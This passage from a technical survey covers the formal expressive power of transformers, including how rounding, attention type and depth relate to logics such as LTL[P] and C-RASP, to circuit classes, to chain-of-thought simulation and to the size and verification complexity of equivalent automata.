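The quotient is zero or positive exactly when A is greater than B. Otherwise it is negative, but possibly tiny. With 500,000 of each token, for example, it is −1/1,000,001. The number format in the proof always rounds down, so with eight binary digits after the point, this value becomes −1/256. The feedforward network then maps negative numbers to 0 and all others to 1.

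The construction depends on this rounding rule. If the network rounded to the nearest number, −1/1,000,001 would become 0, and the layer's output would wrongly indicate more a's than b's. In Yang and Chiang's earlier proof for exact numbers, layer normalisation serves the same purpose by scaling the result up to a fixed size, however small it is.

The translation from network to formula goes bit by bit:

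1. As in the translation to LTL[P], the formula treats each possible query separately, so each term in the two sums depends only on position j.
2. For each bit of these terms, the formula counts the positions where the bit is 1. Multiplying each count by the value of its bit and adding up the results gives the exact numerator and denominator.
3. Long division gives the bits of the quotient. For example, a positive quotient is at least ½ if twice the numerator is at least the denominator. Each step compares sums of counts, and none has to multiply one count by another.
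4. For the feedforward network, the formula lists the possible inputs, again as for LTL[P].

Each attention layer adds one level of counting, which is why the number of layers equals the depth of the formula.

If the network also rounds its running totals, adding the terms in increasing order, every count in step 2 has a cap. The comparisons in step 3 then reduce to a finite list of cases, and LTL[P] can express each case with nested P's. So whether a transformer can recognise copies of ab depends on where rounding happens. This is true whether the output is read at the last token or at an end-of-string symbol, because LTL[P] cannot define the language at either position.

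### Which idealisation is closer to practice

No real processor adds exactly, so full rounding is the more faithful model of a fixed machine on strings of every length, but exact sums can be the better approximation at practical lengths. A processor that keeps its totals in 32-bit floating point counts exactly up to 16,777,216, about 65 times a context window of 256,000 tokens. Floating-point formats also distinguish small negative numbers from zero. Even the standard 16-bit format rounds −1/256,001 to a negative number, so the final rounding keeps the sign that decides "more a's than b's".

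This works only if the head itself subtracts one count from the other. Suppose instead that one head computes the proportion of a's, another computes the proportion of b's, and the feedforward network compares them. With 100,001 a's and 100,000 b's, both proportions round to 0.5 in the standard 16-bit format, so the feedforward network receives two equal values.

Uneven scores also cause rounding errors, even when the string is much shorter than the window. If one token's score is 18 higher than all the others, its exponential is about 66 million times as large as each of theirs. Once a 32-bit total includes that exponential, adding any one of the smaller ones leaves the total unchanged.

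C-RASP is therefore the better guide to attention heads that spread their attention evenly and store their totals in many bits. LTL[P] better fits narrow formats, such as 8-bit totals, and is the safer basis for claims about all input lengths. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang list as a limitation that their model differs from both transformers with exact numbers and earlier fixed-precision models.

### What one more layer buys

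The exact match preserves depth, so a proof about the depth of formulas also applies to the number of layers. Let Lₖ be the set of strings made up of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For example, L₃ contains aabbba. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves that k + 1 layers are enough to recognise Lₖ₊₁, but k layers are not.

For the positive half, a string belongs to L₃ exactly when one can obtain aba, but not bab, by deleting tokens. The formula for "one can obtain aba" is

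#[ a ∧ #[ b ∧ #[a] ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1

and each further block takes one more nested count.

In the single-layer case of the negative half, a formula of depth 1 depends only on the last token and on how many times each token occurs, so it cannot separate aabb, which is in L₂, from abab, which is not.

For more layers, the proof treats a string as a path in the plane that moves right for each a and up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as 2·#[a] ≤ 3·#[b], is true on one side of a line and false on the other. A formula has finitely many of these lines, so any large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, of whatever size we need, that no line crosses.

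The proof then keeps only the strings whose path follows a fixed route to the lower left corner of the small rectangle and another fixed route from its upper right corner. The innermost comparisons never change inside the rectangle, and outside it they depend only on the position and the total counts. We can therefore replace each comparison with a statement about position, which lowers the depth of the formula by one but adds one more block to the fixed beginning.

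Repeating this turns a depth-k formula for Lₖ₊₁ into a depth-1 formula, which cannot depend on the order of the tokens inside the last rectangle. But membership in Lₖ₊₁ does depend on that order. For k = 2, the strings begin with a's followed by b's and end with a's. If the middle consists of b's and then a's, the whole string has three blocks and belongs to L₃, but if the same a's come before the b's, it has five blocks and does not belong to L₃.

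Predicting the next token in a string of Lₘ is easier than recognising Lₘ, because the string is known to start with an a and the current token gives the latest block. Formulas of depth k are therefore enough for m = k + 2 but not for m = k + 3.

The hierarchy still holds with positional encodings, but the languages that separate its levels need padding. The padded language Eₖ consists of the strings of Lₖ with any number of e's inserted anywhere. The proof inserts so many e's that the remainders of positions and the few tokens just before a position give no useful information. It covers sine and cosine encodings and rotary encodings if they repeat exactly. It also covers ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance.

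Earlier work had also separated soft-attention transformers by depth. A 2024 result by Clayton Sanford and colleagues relies on an unproved conjecture about parallel computation. Lijie Chen and colleagues separated them without a conjecture, but their networks change with the input length. The C-RASP hierarchy also requires no conjecture, and it applies to single networks that handle every input length.

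### Logics that give only one bound

Before C-RASP, the best lower bound for soft attention was FOC[+; MOD], a logic by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay. It can count the positions that satisfy a condition, add such counts, and test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number, but it cannot compare two positions. For example, it can express "there are as many a's at odd positions as b's at even ones".

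Yang and Chiang show that FOC[+; MOD] cannot define balanced brackets. For every sentence of the logic, there is a distance M such that swapping two tokens exactly M positions apart never changes whether the sentence is true. But in a string of M opening brackets followed by M closing ones, swapping the first token with the one M places later breaks the balance. For M = 2, the swap turns (()) into )((). C-RASP with remainders contains FOC[+; MOD] and can define balanced brackets, so it is a strictly better lower bound.

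Merrill and Sabharwal proved that first-order logic with majority quantifiers and a predicate for the binary digits of a position is an upper bound on what log-precision transformers can compute. A majority quantifier states that a formula is true at more than half of the positions. It can replace "there exists" if it applies to several formulas at once. Suppose it applies to φ and a formula that is always true. Over n positions, the second formula makes n of the 2n truth values true, so a single position that satisfies φ produces a majority.

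This result comes without a matching lower bound. Yang and Chiang write that the gap between C-RASP and the majority logic appears large, because the majority logic can express multiplication of whole numbers and they suspect that C-RASP cannot.

Barceló and colleagues proved a lower bound for average hard attention using LTL with counting. This logic can count both before and after the current position, compare sums of counts, and use any numerical predicate about a single position. It can define parity because the number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd position x, the number of positions up to x equals the number of 1s in the whole string.

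In 2024, Yang and Chiang pointed out that nobody knew whether soft attention could simulate average hard attention, so this bound did not carry over to soft attention. In 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta reported that soft attention can simulate most variants of hard attention using positional encodings or other techniques.

| Arithmetic | Attention | Logic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision, rounding everywhere | soft, strict mask | LTL[P] | exact match |
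| Fixed precision except inside attention | soft, masked | C-RASP | exact match |
| Logarithmic precision | soft | first-order logic with majority | upper bound |
| Exact | soft, masked | C-RASP | lower bound |
| Exact | average hard, with positional encodings | LTL with counting | lower bound |

### AC⁰, TC⁰ and NC¹

Circuit classes give a common scale for these results. A Boolean circuit feeds the input bits through a network of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A class allows one circuit for each input length and limits how fast the circuits may grow. In all three of the following classes, the number of gates is at most a polynomial in n:

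- AC⁰ has constant depth and uses "and", "or" and "not" gates, where "and" and "or" can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also has constant depth and adds majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ has depth proportional to log n, and each gate takes at most two inputs.

AC⁰ lies inside TC⁰, which lies inside NC¹. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, but TC⁰ circuits can. A majority gate padded with constant inputs can test whether at least k bits are 1, so a TC⁰ circuit can check in parallel, for every odd k, whether exactly k bits are 1.

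Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC⁰, even with exact numbers and arbitrary positional encodings. Lin and Barcelo sketch the proof. For inputs of length n, the first layer receives at most a constant times n different vectors. Each new vector depends on two old ones, so a layer at most squares the number of possible vectors, up to a constant. After a fixed number of layers, this number is still polynomial in n, so a label of order log n bits can identify each vector. Circuits of constant depth can then look up the attention scores in tables and find the position that attention selects.

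Transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise only languages in TC⁰, because constant-depth threshold circuits can add n numbers of that precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's majority logic defines exactly the languages in uniform TC⁰, the version of TC⁰ in which a single simple procedure describes the circuits for every input length.

NC¹ contains every regular language because a circuit can run a finite automaton in parallel. The circuit computes each token's effect on the states, then repeatedly combines neighbouring effects in pairs. About log₂ n rounds are enough for n tokens, and each round has constant depth.

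It is unknown whether TC⁰ also contains every regular language. One of the hardest cases is tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so TC⁰ contains it only if the two classes are equal.

### Which limits depend on an open question

Several of the limits have been proved without relying on a conjecture. Transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute parity or majority, because AC⁰ contains neither. The limits of LTL[P] and the depth hierarchy for C-RASP were proved by direct arguments about formulas. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang extended the depth hierarchy to a logic that counts in both directions, which matches a uniform class of threshold circuits of linear size. This proved for the first time that greater depth makes these circuits strictly more powerful.

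Transformers with logarithmic precision also cannot solve some very hard problems, and this result does not depend on any conjecture. Every problem in uniform TC⁰ can be solved with memory of order log n, and a classical theorem shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems. These transformers therefore cannot correctly determine the truth of every Boolean formula with "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers.

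Limits on easier problems depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on it when they state that no fixed number of layers lets log-precision transformers recognise all regular languages at all lengths. If the two classes were equal, that conclusion would lose its support, but it would not follow that the transformers can recognise all regular languages, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what they can do.

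The question still appears to be open in December 2026, despite a year of major results in complexity theory. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, and none of their titles concerns TC⁰ and NC¹. The blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof, published by Anthropic in November, that separates two classes of polynomials. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it does not settle what Boolean circuits with majority gates can do.

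Most theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. Many hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with an explicit faster algorithm.

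## Encoder–decoder models, repeating output and intermediate steps

Most of the limits so far apply to a network that accepts or rejects a string after one pass over it. A model that generates text runs again for every new token, and each run takes in the tokens it has already produced. Ahvonen and colleagues proved that this feedback does not enlarge the set of languages that encoder–decoder models with rounded numbers and no position information can recognise. Other researchers, using different assumptions about precision, position information and network size, have proved that feedback lets a transformer carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

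### Equivalence at three stages of the output

The matching logic is GPTL⁻. Its operator G≥k counts positions in the encoder's input, and its operator P refers to earlier decoder tokens. For example, G≥2 c ∧ P a is true at a decoder position if the encoder's input contains at least two c's and an a occurs earlier in the decoder's string. Ahvonen and colleagues prove the match at three stages of the output, and it also covers their CPG-automata.

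The earliest stage is the raw numbers that the decoder computes before the final softmax. The three translations described earlier prove that the logic and the network match at this stage, with one formula for each bit of each number. In the direction from logic to network, each formula gets an output number that is always 0 or 1.

The final softmax turns the raw numbers into a probability for each token. Formulas can produce bit strings that no softmax outputs, such as one that gives every token probability 1, so a transformer cannot always match a formula's output exactly. Ahvonen and colleagues instead fix a similarity relation, such as "no probability differs by more than 0.01", and require the transformer's output to be similar to the formula's wherever a softmax can produce a similar one. Their theorem holds for every such relation, including, trivially, one under which no two outputs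 are similar, so its strength depends on the relation chosen.

The last stage compares systems by the tokens they generate. Two systems are equivalent if they generate the same sequence for every input. This stage needs no similarity relation. The decoder starts with the beginning-of-string token. At each step, a function f turns the output at the last position into a token, for example the most probable one, and the system appends it to the decoder's string. Generation stops at the end-of-string token. To imitate a set of formulas, the network encodes their truth values as a binary number b and outputs the vector (b, 0, …, 0). In a large enough number format, the softmax gives a different distribution for each b, so a suitable f can recover b and pick the right token.

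The theorems also hold for the usual mask, under which each position attends to itself. The operator "at least k decoder positions, up to and including this one, satisfy φ" then replaces P. Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. For example, P φ means that the number of such positions is at least 2 where φ is true and at least 1 where φ is false. The two masks are therefore equally powerful with this arithmetic, although the usual mask is weaker under Li and Cotterell's assumptions.

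### Commutative star-free languages

To use such a model as a recogniser, one gives the string to the encoder and accepts it if the decoder ever generates a designated token. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that these models recognise exactly the commutative star-free languages. A language is commutative if reordering the tokens of a string never changes whether the string belongs to the language.

The upper bound holds because an encoder without position information gives the decoder only the count of each token, capped at some k, as the comparison of aab and aaab illustrated. The first generated token depends only on these capped counts, and each later token depends only on the counts and the tokens generated before it, so running the model for longer provides no further information about the input.

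For the lower bound, take any set of combinations of capped counts that the model should accept. A formula can describe each combination with G≥k and join the descriptions with "or". It does not need P, so it belongs to counting propositional logic, the part of GPTL⁻ without P. The decoder evaluates the formula at its first position and outputs the accepting token if the formula is true. Otherwise it outputs some other token at every step. One step is enough, and the recognised languages are the same if the model accepts or rejects without generating anything.

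It remains to show that capped counts define exactly the commutative star-free languages. Consider "exactly five a's", which the formula G≥5 a ∧ ¬G≥6 a defines. If B stands for (∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ)ᶜ, the set of strings without an a, then the star-free expression

B a B a B a B a B a B

describes the same language. Similar expressions work for every other condition on capped counts.

In the other direction, star-free languages are aperiodic, so beyond some number n, further repetitions of a block of tokens do not affect membership. If the language is also commutative, we can sort the tokens of any string without affecting membership, turning babaa into aaabb. Membership then depends only on the length of each run, counted up to n.

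The table compares encoder–decoder models with decoder-only models under the same assumptions.

| Language | Commutative | Star-free | Encoder–decoder | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five a's | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An a before some b | no | yes | no | yes |
| Last token is a | no | yes | no | no |
| Odd number of a's | yes | no | no | no |
| More a's than b's | yes | no | no | no |

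The cap on counts prevents the encoder–decoder model from recognising "more a's than b's". With exact arithmetic, the results in the first and last rows would swap, as they would for graph transformers. The model could then compare proportions but could not distinguish strings with the same ratio of tokens, a limit that Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic pointed out in 2021.

Adding an encoder makes a model weaker because the string goes to the encoder instead of the decoder. In a decoder-only model, the mask applies to the string itself and reveals some of its order. An encoder–decoder model would recognise everything a decoder-only model does if its decoder were given the string.

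The result also depends heavily on leaving out position information, which the original 2017 design includes. Without it, the encoder produces the same vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so no such model could translate both sentences correctly. Ahvonen and colleagues leave positional encodings for future work.

### Why endless output ends in a loop

If f always picks the same token for the same output, the model either stops or ends in a loop that contains each token at most once. The proof takes the equivalent formulas and defines H as the set of their subformulas that were true at some decoder position before the current one.

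1. A subformula that starts with G≥k depends only on the encoder's input, so its truth value never changes during generation.
2. P ψ is true at the current position exactly when ψ is in H.
3. The current token and H therefore determine the truth value of every subformula. This fixes the next token and the next H.
4. There are finitely many pairs of a token and a set H, so some pair must come up again. From then on the output repeats.
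5. H can only grow, so it stays the same throughout the loop. The current token alone then determines the next one, and no token can occur twice in one round of the loop.

The argument also limits how long the loop can take to begin. With s subformulas, H can change at most s times, so it takes at most s + 1 values. With v tokens besides the beginning-of-string token, at most (s + 1)(v + 1) different pairs can occur before one repeats.

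Such a model therefore cannot print aab for ever. Inside the loop, an a would have to lead to another a on one occasion and to a b on the next. Suppose we try anyway, with the rule that an a leads to another a if it is the first a, and to a b otherwise, while a b always leads to an a:

| Current token | BOS | a | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is P a true here? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
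| Next token | a | a | b | a | b | a |

The output is aababab…, which starts correctly but then repeats ab. A larger formula can count earlier a's with nested P's to print aab correctly any fixed number of times, but every such formula has a limit.

Ahvonen and colleagues note that a similar argument covers decoder-only models. However, the restriction on the loop disappears if the model has a head with an attention window of 1. The model can then check whether the token before the current a is also an a, which is enough to print aab for ever.

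### Describing the output without feedback

The output depends on the input only through capped counts, so there are finitely many cases. In each case, the output is either a finite string or a finite opening followed by a loop. Ahvonen and colleagues use this to describe the whole output with formulas that refer only to the encoder's input.

The description consists of two tables of formulas in counting propositional logic. Each column of a table gives a string of truth values, which f turns into one token. The first table gives the opening of the output, and the second gives the loop. The loop's length can depend on the input, so one reads the columns of the second table from left to right until a token would occur a second time, and then goes back to the first column.

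Suppose the model above runs only if the encoder's input contains at least two c's, and otherwise stops immediately. The first table needs one column, which gives a if G≥2 c is true and the end-of-string symbol otherwise. The second table needs two columns, which give a and b if G≥2 c is true.

Two such tables can be converted back into a transformer whose decoder uses nested P's to count its own tokens up to the length of the first table. After that, the decoder looks up the current token's successor. Each token has only one successor because no token occurs twice in the loop.

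Ahvonen and colleagues add that the theorem still holds if f chooses tokens at random. The definition of the output would then have to change, because a model that picks a or b by coin toss at every step may never settle into a loop. With sampling, it is natural to compare the probabilities that the models assign to each string.

### Which probability distributions a model can define

*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of assigning a number to a string. A classifier computes the number from the vector at the last position. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the end of the string, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that occur. The paper requires the probabilities of all finite continuations of any prefix to add up to 1, which excludes models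 with a nonzero probability of never ending the string.

Autoregressive models and classifiers built from LTL formulas can each assign values to strings in ways the other cannot. An autoregressive model that continues with an a or stops, each with probability ½, gives the string of n a's the probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹. No such classifier can produce these infinitely many different values, because its finitely many formulas have only finitely many combinations of truth values. A classifier can, however, give the value 1 to every string of a's, which is impossible for an autoregressive model because its probabilities over all strings must add up to 1.

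Yang and colleagues show that transformers using unique hard attention with the rightmost rule, LTL and aperiodic deterministic automata, which all define the same languages, also define the same distributions when probabilities are added. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states for the same token, recognise the same languages as deterministic ones, but with probabilities they can define more distributions.

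For example, suppose an automaton first picks one of two states with equal probability. At each step, it prints an a with probability ½ in the first state or ⅓ in the second, and otherwise stops. A longer run of a's makes it more likely that the automaton picked the first state, so the probability of another a rises from about 0.417 at the start to 0.433 after one a and 0.449 after two, approaching ½ without ever reaching it. A deterministic automaton cannot produce these infinitely many different values because it has only one set of next-token probabilities per state. A transformer whose last layer has only finitely many possible vectors cannot produce them either.

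Generation can also help when only the set of possible strings matters. Fixed-precision soft attention cannot recognise the language of copies of ab as a classifier, but it can generate it, because a generator needs only the current token. It allows an a or the end of the string at the start and after every b, and only a b after every a. Fixed-precision soft attention can neither recognise nor generate the language of copies of aab. Yang and colleagues prove this by converting generators into recognisers. The recogniser checks at every position that the generator allowed the token there, which takes one use of the operator Y, "at the previous position". Separating aab from aaab takes two nested Y's, but the conversion adds only one.

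The lack of Y also explains why, in C-RASP, predicting the next token in strings of alternating blocks takes fewer layers than recognising those strings. For rightmost unique hard attention, which can compute Y, generators and recognisers define the same languages.

### How intermediate steps add power

Many language models write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect proven results about decoders that do this. In the table, n is the length of the input.

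| Intermediate tokens | Attention | Precision | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| order log n | soft | fixed | only languages in AC⁰ |
| order log n | soft | logarithmic | only languages in TC⁰ |
| order n | average hard | logarithmic | only languages decidable in time of order n² |
| polynomial in n | average hard | logarithmic | exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time |
| no limit | soft | logarithmic | all that a Turing machine can recognise |

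A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are so few possible chains of thought. With two tokens and log₂ n steps, there are only n possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel.

Longer chains help because they can store intermediate results. To compute the parity of 1011, for example, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one entry for each bit. Each entry depends on the previous entry and the next unread bit. The previous entry is available as the current token, but to find the next bit the model has to match the number of entries written so far with a position in the input. In the encoder–decoder model of Ahvonen and colleagues, all the 1s in the input have the same vector, so the model cannot tell the third bit from the first or fourth.

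Simulating a Turing machine raises the same difficulty. The machine has a state and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. It never writes out the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head:

1. It adds up all the recorded movements to get the head's position.
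2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and writes x, moves right and writes y, moves right again and writes z, then moves left. The movements add up to 1, so the head is now in cell 1. It was last there when it wrote y, so it reads y. If the head has not been in a cell before, the symbol there comes from the input.

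With fixed precision and no position information, the first step fails because sums saturate, and the second fails because P cannot find the most recent position of a given kind. The string of generated tokens grows, but the network extracts only a bounded amount of information from it, namely the current token and the set H.

### What has to grow

Each simulation avoids these failures by letting something grow with the length of the computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares its construction with earlier ones, including the encoder–decoder construction by Pérez and colleagues (2021) and those by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), Hongjian Jiang and colleagues (2025), and Qian Li and Yuyi Wang (2026). In the table, t is the largest number of machine steps the network must handle,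 s is the largest number of tape cells, and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Depth and width | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | order log t | fixed | order t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | order log t | fixed | order t |
| Jiang and colleagues | soft | order t | fixed | exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | hard | fixed | fixed | order t · s^ε |
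| Brösamle and Eckstein | soft | order log log t | order log t | order t |

Precision grows in the first three constructions. Merrill and Sabharwal's network finds the head's position in a single layer by attending equally to all earlier tokens, which works only if the numbers have enough bits to distinguish large sums. Jiang and colleagues simulate counter machines, which store only a few whole numbers. Counter machines can simulate any Turing machine but may need exponentially more steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list this result under logarithmic precision, which agrees with the table because the logarithm of an exponentially long string's length is of order t.

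Li and Wang's construction builds on their constant bit-size result, described earlier, so neither precision nor network size grows. The positional encodings let the network pick out the token at a chosen distance, which depends on how much memory the machine needs, and the recent tokens serve as that memory. The models of Ahvonen and colleagues are therefore confined to loops because they lack position information as well as having fixed precision.

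Brösamle and Eckstein instead let the network grow. They write each position as r binary digits, one per coordinate, so a larger r allows longer strings without requiring more precise numbers. Every entry of the vectors passed between layers is −1, 0 or 1. After every r machine steps, the transformer writes out the position of the machine's head in binary, so it never has to add up more than r movements. It finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, which determines one digit of the position at a time and takes a number of layers proportional to r.

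They first build this network with hard attention and then replace it with soft attention. If the highest score exceeds the next-highest by β, the soft and hard weights over n positions differ in total by at most

2n · e^(−β)

For a million tokens, β = 20 makes this less than 0.005. Multiplying all queries and keys by c multiplies β by c². In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the gap between scores shrinks as the string gets longer, so c would have to grow polynomially with the string's length. Here the gap is at least 1/√d′, where d′ is the dimension of the keys. With d′ = 100, the gap is at least 0.1, and c = 15 is enough for a million tokens. An extra feedforward network after each attention step then rounds every entry within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to that value, removing the remaining error. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that rounding to bfloat16 does no harm up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

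Each such network can still handle at most 2ʳ positions, because it numbers them with r binary digits. The result is therefore about a series of ever larger networks, whereas the theorems of Ahvonen and colleagues are about a single network on inputs of every length.

The size can depend on memory instead of time if the model summarises its work from time to time. It writes down the machine's state, tape and head position, then continues from that summary alone. The network's depth and width are then of order log s, and the longest stretch of text it must process at once is proportional to the number of cells the machine actually uses.

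Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether size or precision matters more by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles. With six layers and no summaries, a model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Adding two layers fixed this, but using 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 made almost no difference. With summaries, six layers were enough. A larger model with summaries, trained on puzzles whose full solutions take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, whose full solutions take one to nine million tokens. These results fit the construction in which the network grows, but they come from one task.

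## The size of equivalent formulas, automata and networks

An exact match guarantees that every network of some kind has an equivalent formula, but the formula may be far too long to write down. The translation through types produces formulas this long because there are so many types. A better translation might produce shorter ones, and to rule that out we need a proof that even the shortest equivalent formula is long.

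Succinctness results compare the sizes of equivalent formulas, automata and networks. The size of any such device is the number of bits needed to write it down. One class of devices is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some sequence of languages, the smallest devices of the second class are exponentially larger than equivalent devices of the first. LTL is exponentially more succinct than finite automata, even though it defines only star-free languages.

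Even a transformer with a single layer of soft attention can be much smaller than an equivalent automaton. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, one with p bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. An automaton for this language needs 2ᵖ + 1 states, or 65,537 for p = 16, because it has to distinguish every count from 0 to 2ᵖ.

### A small network that checks a very long counter

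*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved that transformers can be exponentially more succinct than LTL and recurrent networks, and doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata. The paper calls its transformers fixed-precision, but they use unique hard attention rather than the soft attention of deployed models. The proof uses no positional encodings and needs only strict future masking and the rightmost rule, which together are enough to express all of LTL.

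A simplified version of their languages shows the idea. Each string describes a grid with 2ⁿ columns, row by row. Every cell is a block made up of the column number in binary, a letter a or b, and the separator #. For n = 2, the first rows are:

| Row | Letters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaaa | 00a#01a#10a#11a# |
| 2 | baaa | 00b#01a#10a#11a# |
| 3 | abaa | 00a#01b#10a#11a# |
| 4 | bbaa | 00b#01b#10a#11a# |

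The rows count upwards in binary, with a for 0, b for 1 and the lowest digit on the left. The network accepts a string if it meets three conditions:

1. The column numbers go up by one from block to block and return to zero after the last column.
2. The first row contains only a's and the last row only b's.
3. From one row to the next, the letter in the first column always changes. Any other letter changes exactly when the letter to its left has just changed from b to a.

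To check the third condition, the network has to find the block directly above the current one, which is 2ⁿ blocks back. It first collects the n bits of the column number at each #. If cₖ(i) is the k-th of these bits at position i, an attention head then uses the score

Σₖ [ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) + (1 − cₖ(i)) (1 − cₖ(j)) ] − (0 if j is a #, otherwise 1)

Each term of the sum is 1 if the two bits agree and 0 if they differ. The score is therefore n if j is a # with the same column number, and at most n − 1 otherwise. The rightmost rule selects the most recent such #, which belongs to the row above. A second head finds the previous block in the same row. The size of the network grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has 2^(2ⁿ) rows:

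| n | Columns | Rows | Tokens in the shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 6.3 million |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 960 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 9 × 10²¹ |

Bergsträßer and colleagues use the same layout with tiles instead of letters. Each tile has a number on each of its four sides, and the numbers on touching sides must match. A correct tiling can represent the run of a Turing machine, and the machine in their proof counts with 2ⁿ binary digits.

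### How large the equivalent devices must be

If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer tokens than the automaton has states, because a shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. For n = 6, an equivalent automaton therefore needs more than 9 × 10²¹ states.

A recurrent network reads the string from left to right and updates a fixed set of numbers, its hidden state. If the hidden state has B bits, the network is an automaton with at most 2ᴮ states, so B must be larger than 2ⁿ, which is more than a million bits when n = 20. The recurrent network has to store the whole previous row, while the transformer can attend to it. This comparison covers only the size of the network's description. A transformer running on such a string also has to keep vectors for the previous row in its working memory.

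For LTL, the argument uses the classical translation from formulas to automata, which increases the size at most exponentially. The shortest string that satisfies a formula is therefore at most exponentially long in the formula's size. If the shortest satisfying string has more than 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, the formula's size must be at least exponential in n.

These gaps cannot be wider, because Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every transformer of this kind has an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size, and hence an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. The earlier translation by Yang and colleagues, which went through B-RASP, could produce formulas of doubly exponential size.

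The improvement comes from a bound on how many bits the network's numbers need. A hard attention head multiplies queries by keys, which can double the number of bits, but it uses the resulting scores only to choose a position, and then passes on a copy of an existing vector. Values therefore grow by only a limited number of bits per layer, and each fits into polynomially many bits. There are therefore at most exponentially many possible vectors, and the translation produces one formula for each vector at each layer.

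In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size, because one attention operation can compute the temporal operator "since". Transformers may still be larger than equivalent automata, because the best known translation from aperiodic automata to LTL increases the size exponentially.

### Checking a network through its automaton

Many verification tasks amount to checking whether a network accepts any string, which is called the emptiness problem. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, give the example of a network that should accept an input only if certain keys are always followed directly by a permitted value. The network fails this requirement if it accepts some string in which one of these keys lacks such a value. Explaining a spam filter can raise a similar question, such as whether a given set of suspicious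 words always leads to rejection.

For finite automata, emptiness is easy to decide by following the transitions from the start state. Deciding whether two deterministic automata are equivalent also takes only polynomial time. To use these methods on a transformer, one would first have to convert it to an automaton, and the automaton for the network with n = 6 would have more than 9 × 10²¹ states.

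Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness and equivalence are both EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. This means that they are among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with memory exponential in the size of the network's description, so no method can avoid the difficulty on all networks.

The hardness proof uses the tiling languages. Deciding whether a grid with 2ⁿ columns has a correct tiling is EXPSPACE-complete, and a small network can accept exactly the correct tilings. Equivalence is at least as hard as emptiness, because a network accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to a network that rejects everything. The upper bound comes from translating the network into an exponentially long LTL formula and testing the formula with a known algorithm that uses memory polynomial in the formula's length.

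Therefore, no algorithm can solve either problem in polynomial time for every network. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, since algorithms with exponential memory can provably solve more problems than those with polynomial memory. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some networks.

The result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still have a small automaton. The hard cases contain large counters and have weights set by hand. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such succinct solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters, and trying the symbolic methods that engineers use to verify hardware and software.

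### Easier cases, and cases with no algorithm

Replacing the rightmost rule with the leftmost one makes emptiness easier. A leftmost head always selects the first matching block in the string, so it cannot find the row above. The equivalent logic is then LTL[P], and emptiness is in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

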